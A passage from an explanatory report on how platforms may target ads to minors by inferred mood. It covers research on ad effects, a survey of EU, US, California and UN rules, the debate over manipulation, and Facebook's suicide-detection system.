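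These results come from a simulation that combined surveys of who uses each app, figures for daily minutes, and a market-research firm's estimates of total revenue. The researchers assumed that a minute of use earns the same at any age. Teenagers have less money than adults, so advertisers may pay less to reach them. If a teenager's or child's minute earned half as much as an adult's, the share of Instagram's revenue that comes from minors would fall from 16% to about 9%. The market has grown since 2022, which would tend to raise revenue from minors.

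None of this measures mood-based advertising, and the $11 billion covers every ad that minors saw. But if inferring mood raised revenue from minors by 1%, platforms would gain about $110 million a year in the United States.

### Recognising an ad and resisting it

In 2004 an American Psychological Association task force reviewed the research on television and concluded that children under about seven or eight do not understand that ads are meant to persuade them. Many can tell a commercial from a programme a few years before that age, perhaps because commercials are shorter or louder.

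Teenagers understand what ads are for and may be scornful of them, but it is less clear whether this protects them. Esther Rozendaal and colleagues argued in 2011 that knowing an ad's purpose helps children little if they don't use that knowledge while watching, and that emotional advertising gives them little reason to use it.

Adults have the same trouble. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested pop-up warnings on political messages that closely matched the reader's personality. Tailored messages kept a persuasive advantage even when people saw the warning. Earlier research found that teaching people about their own personalities made them better at spotting tailored ads, but did not check whether the ads then persuaded them less.

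Newer formats make it harder even to recognise an ad. Meguellati and colleagues cite a study in which people often failed to notice personalised ads in a chatbot's answers until they saw a label, and then trusted the chatbot less. A teenager who gets skincare advice from a brand's agent in her chat list has to remember that the friendly messages come from the seller.

Lessons about advertising can do little to help minors with ads chosen by mood. If a girl deletes a selfie and then sees an ad for concealer, she cannot tell from the ad whether the platform chose it because of her age or because she deleted the selfie. Even if she has learned to distrust ads in general, she cannot take into account a reason that nobody has shown her.

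### Food, beauty, diet and gambling ads

Food advertising has the strongest experimental evidence. Emma Boyland and colleagues (2016) pooled experiments in which people saw either ads for unhealthy food or other material and then had a chance to eat. Children ate more after the food ads, while adults did not. Because the experimenters assigned what people saw, the extra eating can be attributed to the ads. The experiments don't show whether ads affect a child's weight years later, which researchers have to study with weaker comparisons.

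*The Advertising Policies of Major Social Media Platforms* (2020) notes that companies such as Facebook and YouTube had been willing to restrict ads for tobacco, alcohol and gambling, but that their policies overlooked children's exposure to unhealthy food. Food companies have moved much of their spending online. In *A Qualitative Analysis of Black and White Adolescents’ Perceptions* (2021), a study of television commercials, many of the teenagers interviewed recalled also seeing the commercials on YouTube, Facebook or Instagram.

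The most relevant experiment on beauty used photos, not ads. Mariska Kleemans and colleagues (2018) showed 144 girls aged 14 to 18 either ordinary Instagram selfies or versions with retouched skin and reshaped bodies. The girls who saw the altered pictures felt worse about their bodies straight afterwards, especially those who tended to compare themselves with others. Cosmetics ads use similar pictures, so they could well have a similar effect. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

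Evidence about diet products and gambling relies much more on surveys, partly because no ethics board would let researchers promote diet pills or betting to children. Surveys may find that teenagers who remember more betting ads gamble more. The ads may have led them to gamble, but teenagers who already bet are also more likely to notice and remember betting ads, and platforms will show them more of them. Following the same teenagers over time helps establish which came first, but it does not rule out something else that caused both, such as having a father who bets.

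Matz and colleagues warned that advertisers could aim online casino ads at people whose personalities make them prone to gambling problems. Advertisers could use mood the same way if people bet more when they feel low.

Research still lacks an experiment that varies both mood and advertising. An ad for a diet product may harm a 15-year-old whatever her mood. To show that mood targeting makes the harm worse, researchers would have to find that the same ad harms her more when she is already unhappy. The result for girls who compare themselves with others points that way, but it concerns a lasting tendency rather than a passing mood. If the ad is equally harmful in any mood, the harm comes from the product and the picture, and mood targeting adds only extra sales.

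### Harms without a purchase

Most people who see an ad buy nothing, so a harm that requires a purchase affects far fewer people than one that requires only seeing the ad. In the earlier hypothetical example, an advertiser shows its concealer ad to the 225,000 teenagers whom the software flagged, and 35,000 of them are in low mood. If it had picked 225,000 teenagers at random, 11,250 would have been. Targeting therefore shows the ad to 23,750 more unhappy teenagers. If 2% of them buy, that makes 475 extra purchases. The other 23,275 buy nothing, but they have still seen an ad about hiding their skin on an evening when they felt low.

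An ad's effect on people who don't buy depends partly on whether they think it was meant for them. Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek (2016) found that adults who believed an ad had targeted them because of their past behaviour took it as a description of themselves, and came to see themselves more that way. For example, an ad for an environmentally friendly product can make people see themselves as more environmentally conscious. The effect appeared only when the description was at least partly accurate. A girl who already dislikes her skin may therefore take a concealer ad as confirmation that her skin is bad, while a cheerful girl may ignore it.

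False labels can do damage in other ways. A boy who jokes about despair may get a feed and ads chosen for someone who means it. He will probably never find out why, so he cannot correct the mistake. If the platform keeps the label, it could also affect choices unrelated to the joke.

More accurate software would produce fewer false labels, but it would intrude more. A correct guess that a girl is miserable reveals something she may not have told her parents. People outside the platform can learn of it too, since a sister using the same tablet may notice the diet ads. The girl loses privacy even if no ad follows, and sales figures don't measure that loss.

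People who know that someone is watching may also keep things to themselves. In a 2013 Facebook study, Adam Kramer, who also led the emotional contagion experiment, and Sauvik Das reported that 71% of 3.9 million users had typed at least one post or comment over 17 days without publishing it. The study shows that holding back is common and that a platform can record it, but not that anyone held back because of advertisers. Most of those people were presumably thinking of their friends.

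Teenagers' views of mood reading are harder to establish. Most of the young Facebook users in Reset Australia's survey were uneasy about profiling for advertising, but the question did not single out mood. Some teenagers might object more to a company estimating their sadness than their taste in trainers, while others might welcome a funnier feed based on their mood and mind only when the estimate is used to sell them something. Researchers would learn more by describing a specific case, such as the deleted selfie, and asking teenagers what they would do differently. A girl who learned that deletions counted as a signal might leave up a photo she hated, or stop posting photos.

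## What laws and court orders restrict

In the auction example, the beauty ad won because a 14-year-old had deleted a selfie and watched half an hour of videos about skin and weight, which raised the platform's estimate of how likely she was to buy concealer. A law or court order would have stopped that ad only if it had kept the platform from using records of that activity in its estimate or kept the videos from reaching her, and many rules that sound relevant do neither.

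Her protection depends heavily on where she lives. Unless stated otherwise, the comparisons here assume that her account gives her real age.

### The European ban on profiling minors for ads

The European Union comes closest to an outright ban on targeting ads to minors by mood. Article 28 of its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, forbids online platforms from showing ads based on profiling when they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which explicitly covers predictions about someone's interests, preferences and behaviour. A forecast of whether a girl will buy concealer, based on what she deleted and watched, fits that definition even if nobody has labelled her mood. The article has no exception for consent, so the ban applies even if she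 or her parents agree to the ads.

In Dublin or Warsaw, then, the beauty brand could not lawfully win the auction that way, but it could still win in other ways. European data protection authorities have advised that sorting people by known facts such as age is not necessarily profiling, so the brand could bid for every 14-year-old in a region and raise its bid on Sunday evenings, when it expects girls to feel low.

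Contextual ads on a personalised feed are harder to classify. The ad system uses only the video to choose the ad, so the ad probably complies, but the feed has already profiled the viewer. The Act's text does not settle the point.

The Act also doesn't require platforms to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor. A 14-year-old registered as 20 can get fully personalised ads unless the platform has some other reason to be reasonably certain of her age. Smaller companies are exempt from Article 28.

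The rules for feeds are looser than those for ads. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, but users have to choose it. In its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, the European Commission recommended that feeds for minors give more weight to what they say they want to see than to signals such as viewing time. Unlike the Act, the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge compliance.

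### Sensitive data and enforcement

Article 26 of the same Act forbids showing people of any age ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. This rule matters to the girl mainly if the platform thinks she is an adult.

The EU's list of sensitive data does not include mood, but it does include health data, such as a diagnosis of depression. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that information can also count as sensitive if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. In that case, publishing the name of someone's partner could disclose the person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a score built to predict depression probably counts as health data, whereas a score for temporary boredom does not. The several hundred unlabeled numbers that represent a user are harder to classify,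 because someone could perhaps use them to infer depression, but the company may never have done so.

Article 26 has had a modest known effect on advertising so far. In June 2024, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups, after civil society groups complained that this could be used to reach people by sensitive traits. Outsiders could see this targeting option on a menu.

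The Commission's larger cases have concerned other duties. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta in May 2024, partly over the protection of minors. In February 2026 it told TikTok that, in its preliminary view, features such as infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations breached the Act. Its first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of ads and obstacles to researchers. These cases did not establish whether any platform was profiling known minors for ads.

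Proving that would take either the paired test accounts described earlier or the platform's internal records. The Act lets the Commission demand records and lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms. It also entitles users to see the main parameters behind each ad. If the decisive parameter is one unnamed number among hundreds, the girl could receive an accurate explanation that reveals nothing about her mood.

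### The AI Act's narrow definition of emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act regulates "emotion recognition systems", which Article 3 defines as systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice, so a caption or a deleted photo does not count. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the definition therefore covers software that infers emotions from the way a person types, but not software that infers them from written text.

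A girl types "I hate how I look" slowly, with many corrections. Under the European definition, a program that guesses her mood from her typing rhythm is an emotion recognition system, but a language model that reads the sentence is not, even though the sentence is much better evidence of her mood. The webcam software in the Hellmann's campaign, which ran in Brazil, would fall under the definition if used in Europe.

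Even among systems that meet the definition, the Act bans only those used in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. Elsewhere, it treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires operators to tell people when they are exposed to it. These rules do not apply to the beauty ad because it involves no biometric data.

Article 5 of the Act also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because an effect is enough, the ban does not require intent, and an ad delivery system that learned by itself to exploit such vulnerabilities could in principle breach it.

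Significant harm would be hard to show. One concealer ad almost certainly doesn't qualify. The case would be far stronger if a system repeatedly delivered diet pill ads to girls with eating disorders. A regulator would then need evidence of how those ads affected the girls, and the research described in the previous section supplies little of it. The clause also lists age but not mood, so it doesn't protect adults on the basis of unhappiness alone.

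The EU directive on unfair commercial practices may also apply. It counts exploiting a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement as undue influence, but only if it is one "of which the trader is aware". If software has learned that people who linger on sad videos click more, the brand does not know that a particular girl is distressed, and perhaps nobody at the platform does either.

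The planned Digital Fairness Act could close that gap. It follows a 2024 review of consumer law that identified personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities as a problem. The Commission consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act does not restrict anyone yet. Its effect on ads like this one will depend largely on whether the final wording requires the trader to know about the vulnerability.

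### American law for children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998, covers services that are aimed at children under 13 or actually know that a particular user is under 13. They must get a parent's consent before collecting personal information, including identifiers used to recognise the same device over time. A service therefore needs consent to track a ten-year-old's viewing to choose her ads, but not to show her contextual ads. Like Article 28 in Europe, COPPA covers mood signals even when they aren't labelled as such, because it regulates the records themselves, whatever software later infers from them.

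The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, amended its rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply. Operators now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's information to other companies for purposes such as advertising, and they may not keep the information indefinitely. The rule now counts biometric identifiers such as voiceprints as personal information.

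None of this helps a 14-year-old, so under federal children's privacy law the platform can still show her the beauty ad. The best-known bill to extend the law, often called COPPA 2.0, would cover everyone under 17 and bar ads directed at individual children or teenagers on the basis of their personal information. That information would include the platform's own records of her deletion and viewing, so she would not be shown the ad. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a package, but the House did not take it up before the session ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

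In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission proposed changing an existing privacy order that applies only to Meta, so that the company could no longer profit from data about users under 18. Meta could still have used the data to run its services and keep them secure. It challenged the proposal in court. Such a term would stop the beauty ad and prevent Meta from using the girl's records to improve its forecasts for other people's ads.

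### State laws on ads to teenagers

Several states restrict targeted advertising to teenagers. Maryland bans targeted advertising to anyone a company knew or should have known was under 18. Oregon has had a similar ban for under-16s since January 2026.

These bans are much narrower than the European one because they define targeted advertising as ads selected from a person's activity across the websites and apps of different companies. Ads based on what someone does inside a company's own service do not count. The 15-year-old who looked at trainers in an online shop would benefit, because a social media company could not use that visit to choose his ads. The girl deleted her photo and watched her videos inside a single app, so the bans do not cover the beauty ad. Facebook made the same distinction in its 2021 reply to campaigners.

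Under New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, a service that knows a user is between 13 and 17 may use the teenager's personal data only with the teenager's informed consent or where strictly necessary for a permitted purpose. Advertising is not a permitted purpose. If the girl lives in Buffalo and has not consented, the platform may not use her deletion in its forecast, even if it does not know what the deletion means. The consent rule is the weak point because it leaves the decision to a 14-year-old, although the law restricts how a service may ask her.

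### California's rules for companion chatbots

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, a companion chatbot bill also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Its advertising rules take effect on 1 July 2027 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). A second companion chatbot bill, AB 2023, did not become law. It went to the inactive file on 30 August at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, the author of SB 1119, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026).

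The advertising clause narrowed as the legislation progressed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) summarised the April version of SB 1119, which would have barred a chatbot's operator from targeting advertising at a child, "including through product placement in conversational chats". Read literally, the clause could have covered every ad an operator targets at a child anywhere. Meta runs both chatbots and Instagram, so the beauty ad might have been illegal, though a court might well have limited the clause to ads connected with the chatbot. In June, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) described a version of AB 2023 that barred only targeting that used data about the child.

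The law as enacted has several parts, and a child in it means anyone under 18. An operator may not:

- show a child ads based on activity across different companies' services
- target ads at a child "using personal information about the child in a conversational chat"
- sell personal information that it gathered from a child through the chatbot
- use that information for anything beyond a few purposes, such as providing a service the child asked for, protecting safety or obeying the law

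The second of these is ambiguous, because the chat could be where the ad appears or where the information came from. The last one makes this less important. If a girl tells a companion chatbot "I hate how my skin looks in photos", the operator should not be able to pass that on to an ad auction in another app under either reading.

Contextual ads inside the chat remain legal if they suit the child's age and are clearly labelled. To choose them, the operator may use the child's age, approximate location and device, and anything in the session related to her "expressed interest in goods or services". It may not use that information to profile her. Asking which foundation covers spots expresses an interest in goods, but saying she hates her skin does so only if someone interprets it as a request for skincare.

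Listing the data an ad system may use is a promising way to regulate mood targeting. Enforcing a ban on "emotional targeting" requires proving that a number in a model stands for an emotion. A list of permitted data excludes mood signals without anyone having to identify them, except where they overlap with a permitted item, as a conversation about spots does.

The law also distinguishes detecting distress from selling to distressed people. Operators that admit children must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and in serious cases they must notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This requires software that detects how a child feels. The law lets operators use the child's information for safety but gives them no such permission for advertising.

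By default, chatbots must also stop carrying a child's past conversations into new ones. Without those past conversations, software could not build a personal baseline from the child's chats. Parents can change this setting, and the rules for users aged 16 and 17 are somewhat looser.

The law changes nothing for the girl who deleted her selfie, though, because she never told a chatbot anything. The platform made its forecast from her behaviour in its own photo and video app.

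The law's definition of chatbots also excludes bots used only for customer service or business purposes, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes. That exclusion probably covers the brand-run agents on Snapchat and Fenty Beauty's adviser on WhatsApp, whose purpose is to sell. The ban on ads in a conversation does not apply to recommendations that the user explicitly requests.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. An operator that negligently misused the chats of 10,000 teenagers could face a penalty of up to $50 million. A family can sue over some violations, including prohibited ads in a conversation, but only for actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, so a girl who felt somewhat worse after seeing a skincare ad would have no case.

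### California's design rules

California's AB 2246 would bar businesses from profiling a child by default, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2246* (2026). It would do so by amending the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which covers services that children are likely to use. The bill had passed both houses by early September. MLex's *California governor signs state's Age-Appropriate Design Code into law* (2026) reported the signing on 10 September, but its summary describes a ban on addictive features for under-16s, which is in a different bill, AB 1709.

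A ban on default profiling would probably stop the beauty ad, since a forecast built from the girl's behaviour is profiling. The strength of that protection would depend on the exceptions and on whether she could switch profiling on. The code's risk assessments are weaker, because a company can assess a risk and carry on. They cover whether algorithms and targeted advertising systems could harm children, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Courts may also decide whether these rules apply, as a federal judge blocked the original 2022 code on free-speech grounds.

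Newsom signed AB 1709 the same day, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026). The bill began as a ban on social media for young people. EPIC (2026), a privacy group in Washington, says it helped change the bill into a rule that bars platforms from offering addictive design features to users under 16. The rule is not about ads, but it could still affect the auction if it ends up limiting personalised feeds, since the girl might then never see half an hour of videos about skin and weight.

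### The Meta judgment of August 2026

Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing features that drove compulsive use, misleading the public about safety and illegally collecting data from children under 13. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides had agreed to. Meta, which denies wrongdoing, will pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). About 30% of the money depends on Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopting measures similar to Meta's and making comparable payments, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026).

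The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no counts of likes and reactions, and no filters that imitate cosmetic procedures
- the option of a feed that is not personalised

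The judgment also limits how often Meta may show teenagers distressing content. It does not restrict Meta from inferring a teenager's mood or showing ads to users aged 13 to 17. Meta's earlier promise to let advertisers target teenagers only by age and location therefore remains the company's own policy.

Even so, two of the terms could affect the beauty ad indirectly. Suppose the girl had chosen the non-personalised feed and so had not seen the videos, which accounted for most of the rise in her predicted action rate. The deletion alone would have raised the rate by 0.01 points to 0.11%, making the ad worth 1.1 cents, and the game ad would have won at 1.25 cents. The limit on distressing content could have the same effect if videos about skin and weight count as distressing.

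This depends on her switching on the feed, which Meta has until about the end of December 2026 to offer. A teenager who likes her personalised feed has little reason to switch, especially on a bad evening. She could also search for the videos herself. If the two ads were closer in value, the deletion alone could still decide the auction.

The time limits reduce the number of ads but do not restrict how ads are chosen. If each item takes six seconds and every fifth item is an ad, two hours of scrolling would still include 240 ads.

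To find and remove children under 13, Meta needs a model trained on examples of how they use its apps, and keeping those examples would normally raise COPPA problems. The judgment lets Meta keep some of this data for age checks. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*, the states gave up their child-privacy claims over the data the model needs in return for Meta's other commitments. The judgment also bars Meta from using the data it keeps for advertising. This is the only explicit limit on advertising data, and it protects children who are not supposed to have accounts.

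EPIC notes that Meta may go on using behavioural data to keep people in its apps. Stronger age checks, due within a year, could still affect advertising, because Meta's own limits on teenagers' ads would apply to more people if it identified more of the 14-year-olds who are registered as 20. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and may raise concerns with the attorneys general. But the auditor's job is to check compliance with the judgment, and targeting an ad to a girl's mood would not violate it.

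One term of the judgment bars Meta from making false or misleading claims about its safety features. If Meta presented its ad limits for teenagers as a safety feature and its delivery system ignored them, the states might have a case, but they would first have to discover the failure.

### New Mexico and Los Angeles

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta after finding that the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood.

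New Mexico then asked the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, to order changes to the recommendation algorithms that carry ads on Facebook and Instagram, which might have affected the ads teenagers see. He refused on 6 August and instead ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a five-year fund, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* reports that $420 million of that is for treating young people.

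### The United Nations and account bans

The broadest text, General Comment 25 (2021) of the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, has no direct legal force. The committee monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member state except the United States has ratified. In the comment, it told governments to prohibit by law the profiling or targeting of children for commercial purposes on the basis of "a digital record of their actual or inferred characteristics", including group data. It also called for a ban on using neuromarketing and emotional analytics to promote products to children, directly or indirectly.

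A country that wrote this into law would stop the beauty ad, because the girl's predicted action rate is an inferred characteristic. The law would also cover a practice that the European ban misses, in which a brand raises its bids on Sundays because a platform has told it that teenage girls feel low then. That brand would be using group data about children's inferred feelings. The committee can criticise governments that ignore its advice, but it cannot fine a platform.

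Some governments have moved to bar younger teenagers from social media. Australia's age limit, which took effect in December 2025, bars under-16s from having accounts on platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. It led to the closure of 4.7 million accounts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Covered platforms* (2026). France and Denmark have pursued limits at 15.

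An account ban stops the beauty ad by removing the account whose deletions and viewing the platform would have used. It covers every mood signal in that account, labelled or not, and everything else the girl did there. However, it does not protect 16- and 17-year-olds or children who get past the age check. Some platforms also show videos and ads to people who are not logged in, and they can still base those ads on what someone has watched on the same device.

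### The rules side by side

| Rule | Ages | What it forbids | Does it reach unlabelled mood signals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Under 18, if the platform is reasonably certain | Ads based on profiling | Yes, and it stops the beauty ad |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 26 | All | Ads based on profiling with sensitive data | Only if the signals reveal health or another listed category |
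| EU AI Act, emotion recognition | All | Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in schools | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 on vulnerability | Anyone vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | Exploiting the vulnerability in a way likely to cause significant harm | In principle, but one cosmetics ad would not meet the threshold |
| COPPA (US) | Under 13 | Collecting personal information without a parent's consent | Yes, but not for a 14-year-old |
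| COPPA 2.0 (US bill) | Under 17 | Ads directed at individuals using their personal information | Yes, if enacted |
| Maryland and Oregon privacy laws | Under 18 in Maryland, under 16 in Oregon | Ads based on activity across different companies' services | Only signals from other companies' sites and apps |
| New York Child Data Protection Act | Under 18 | Using personal data for ads without consent | Yes, unless the teenager consents |
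| California SB 1119, from July 2027 | Under 18 | Using companion-chatbot data for ads, apart from limited contextual ones | Yes in chats, no in feeds |
| California AB 2246 | Children | Profiling by default | Probably, depending on exceptions |
| Meta consent judgment | Under 13 for the advertising term | Using data kept for age checks to advertise | No, though the optional feed may remove some signals |
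| UN General Comment 25 | Under 18 | Asks states to ban commercial profiling and emotional analytics | Yes, including group data, but it binds no company |
| Australia's account ban | Under 16 | Holding an account on listed platforms | Yes, by removing the account |

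## The arguments for and against restricting it for children

The European Union forbids platforms from using a 14-year-old's behaviour to choose the concealer ad, while most American states allow it. Whether those states should follow Europe depends first on what, if anything, is wrong with the ad.

### Manipulation and ordinary advertising

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to a buyer's judgement, and coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative. Manipulation exploits a weakness in how she makes decisions, without her noticing. Their opening example is the 2017 Facebook document, which they treat as proof that advertisers could reach teenagers at moments of insecurity. That goes beyond the published evidence, but their argument applies to any company that does target teenagers at such moments.

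A girl who is shown a concealer ad because she deleted a selfie can recognise it as an ad and know that somebody wants her money, but she can't see that the deletion triggered it. She therefore has no reason to wonder whether she would want concealer on another day.

The usual argument against restriction is that all advertising works on feelings. Perfume ads appeal to romance and insurance ads to fear, and neither needs software to do so. Calo, a law professor, takes this view seriously in an early analysis of digital market manipulation (2014). He discusses John Calfee's 1997 book *Fear of Persuasion*, which argued against regulating advertising, and concedes that a popular book or study warns about marketing every decade or so.

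Calo answers that older selling was either personal or systematic. A shop assistant can notice that a customer has been crying and steer her towards the lipstick, but can serve only one customer at a time. A billboard reaches thousands but shows them all the same thing. Software can tailor the pitch to each of millions of people, which Calo calls "the systemization of the personal". Susser and colleagues similarly argue that television ads exploit weaknesses nearly everyone shares, whereas online ads can exploit those of a particular person.

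This answers the claim that nothing has changed, but it doesn't show that the change is large. Matching beauty ads to personality brought one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women who saw them. Some mood advertising also uses older methods. *Making Vulnerability* (Tseng, 2025) describes a 2013 study by the marketing firm PHD, which claimed that women tend to feel less attractive on Monday mornings and offered advertisers targeting advice. A brand could act on that claim by scheduling its ads, without inferring any individual's mood.

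Calo disagrees with Susser and colleagues about when manipulation becomes a problem. Calo wants courts and regulators to step in only where the interests of the firm and the customer clearly diverge. He compares this with estate agents who act for house buyers but earn a commission on the price, so they gain when their client pays more. Some jurisdictions require these agents to deal fairly with the buyer. By this test, a website that enlarges its text for someone with poor eyesight is fine. The concealer ad is harder to judge, because the girl may be glad she bought the concealer, and Calo accepts that people disagree about whether more relevant ads serve the customer.

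Susser and colleagues think it is wrong to exploit the girl's bad evening even if she is no worse off for it, because people want to make their own choices, even bad ones. They borrow an example from the philosopher T.M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose his own furniture though a decorator might do it better. On this view, the ad would still be wrong if she liked the concealer or would have bought it anyway. Someone who agrees with them needs to know only how the platform chose the ad, whereas someone who agrees with Calo needs to know what happened to her afterwards.

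Their account is hard to apply to delivery systems that learn by themselves. They would judge a practice by whether the influencer tried to conceal it, meant to exploit a vulnerability and targeted individuals. In the auction example nobody meant to exploit anything, since the brand wanted sales and the engineers wanted accurate forecasts. Martin (2022), in *Manipulation, Privacy, & Choice*, avoids this difficulty by arguing that a firm in a position to manipulate already threatens people's autonomy and the legitimacy of markets. That may be too broad, since it could cover most large retailers. A narrower standard would hold a platform responsible if it knows that its system could learn to exploit low moods and doesn't check whether it has.

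### Consent and teenagers' own rights

Kopp argues that consent to mood-targeted advertising is unreliable, whether a minor or a parent gives it, because neither can see what the system does. She cites a study of ads in chatbot conversations in which only 35.2% of adults believed they could identify the advertising. She also cites research that found that labeling a post as paid advertising no longer protects teenagers who feel close to the influencer.

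One argument against restriction is that teenagers have rights of their own. EPIC (2026), in a letter to a California Senate committee, points out that the US Supreme Court treats minors' speech rights as almost as broad as adults' and has recognised a right to use social media. It adds that teenagers in marginalised groups, especially LGBTQ teenagers, may find acceptance online that they lack at home. Greene (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* that only parents can loosen the settlement's limits, and that they receive a great deal of information about their child's online life in exchange.

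These are good objections to account bans and to some kinds of parental control, but they have little force against a ban on profiling for ads. A 16-year-old under the European rule can still read, post, join groups, search for concealer and see ads for it. She loses only the option of having ads matched to her behaviour. Some teenagers may want that option, and European law is slightly awkward here, because a 16-year-old can consent to a platform using her data but not to personalised ads. Still, this is a much smaller loss than losing an account.

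### Missing evidence

American consumer law usually requires harm. As Calo notes, the Federal Trade Commission can call a practice unfair only if it finds an injury that is substantial, not reasonably avoidable by consumers, and not outweighed by benefits. The girl can hardly avoid an injury whose cause she doesn't know about, but one skincare ad is a small injury, and no experiment has tested whether her mood made it worse. A sceptic can fairly ask why a legislature should forbid something whose effect on teenagers is unknown.

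One answer is that the companies hold the data. Holly Grosshans of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media said in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) that she would have preferred the trial of Meta to continue, so that the public could hear what the company knew and when. The settlement ended the trial before Mark Zuckerberg testified.

Platforms' silence on whether mood is linked to sales is weak evidence either way. A platform that had found no link would have some reason to publish the result. But after the reaction to the contagion experiment and the 2017 leak, a company might prefer to publish nothing about teenagers' feelings.

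A precautionary rule is easier to justify when it costs little. Instagram earned an estimated $310 from each American teenager in 2022. If mood signals accounted for 1% of that, which is a guess, giving them up would cost the company about $3 per teenager a year. Modest evidence of harm would justify that loss, but closing millions of accounts would require far more evidence.

### Facebook's suicide detection

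Software that looks for unhappiness can also find people in danger. Facebook began using machine learning to look for suicidal posts in 2017, and Card (2018), a product director at the company, described the method in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*.

Words such as "kill", "die" and "goodbye" appear in many harmless posts, and an early model sent too many of these posts to human reviewers. To the model, a post saying that someone had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves looked like an emergency. The engineers had few real cases to train on, and the model learned little about jokes when they compared those cases with every other post on Facebook. They got better results with a smaller comparison set, which contained many homework jokes because it used posts that users had reported as possibly suicidal and trained reviewers had then cleared.

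The finished system worked in steps:

1. Classifiers scored the text of the post and the comments below it by how closely they resembled confirmed cases. Comments such as "Tell me where you are" tended to appear in the most urgent cases, and "Call anytime" in less urgent ones.
2. A second model, a random forest, combined these scores with the hour and the day of the week. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions.
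3. A trained reviewer read each flagged post.
4. If the reviewer thought the person was at risk, Facebook showed the person helpline numbers and prompts to contact a friend. In serious cases it could contact the local authorities.

The time of posting mattered because, according to experts Card mentions, people often contemplate suicide in the early morning and on Sundays. The brand in the earlier example uses the same pattern when it raises its bids on Sunday evenings to sell concealer.

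Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported over 100 wellness checks by first responders in a month. By September 2018 the total was over 1,000. That November, MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reported 3,500 alerts over the previous year, or about ten a day. These figures count how often the system led to action but don't measure its accuracy. Card does not say how many of the people were in danger or how many others in danger the software missed.

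A protective purpose does not guarantee a gentle result. The case study *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes how a Facebook employee in Texas reportedly alerted police in India to a 21-year-old man's suicide note. Mumbai police, who had the power to authorise involuntary psychiatric intervention, went to his home. The visit may have saved his life, but it was also a heavy intrusion. According to GOOD, users apparently could not opt out.

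Digital Trends reported that Facebook left the European Union out of the programme because of privacy laws. If the system works, those laws caused some emergencies in Europe to be missed, and a broad ban on inferring feelings could do the same elsewhere.

### Keeping protection apart from selling

When the system launched, SiliconANGLE (2017) asked what else Facebook might do with it. Alex Stamos, then the chief security officer, replied in a tweet that harmful uses of AI would always be a risk, so it was important to set good norms. Norms are easy to abandon, so a firmer safeguard would be to store the suicide score where no advertising system can read it and let an outside auditor inspect the access records. California's chatbot law and the Meta judgment both separate safety uses of particular kinds of data from advertising uses.

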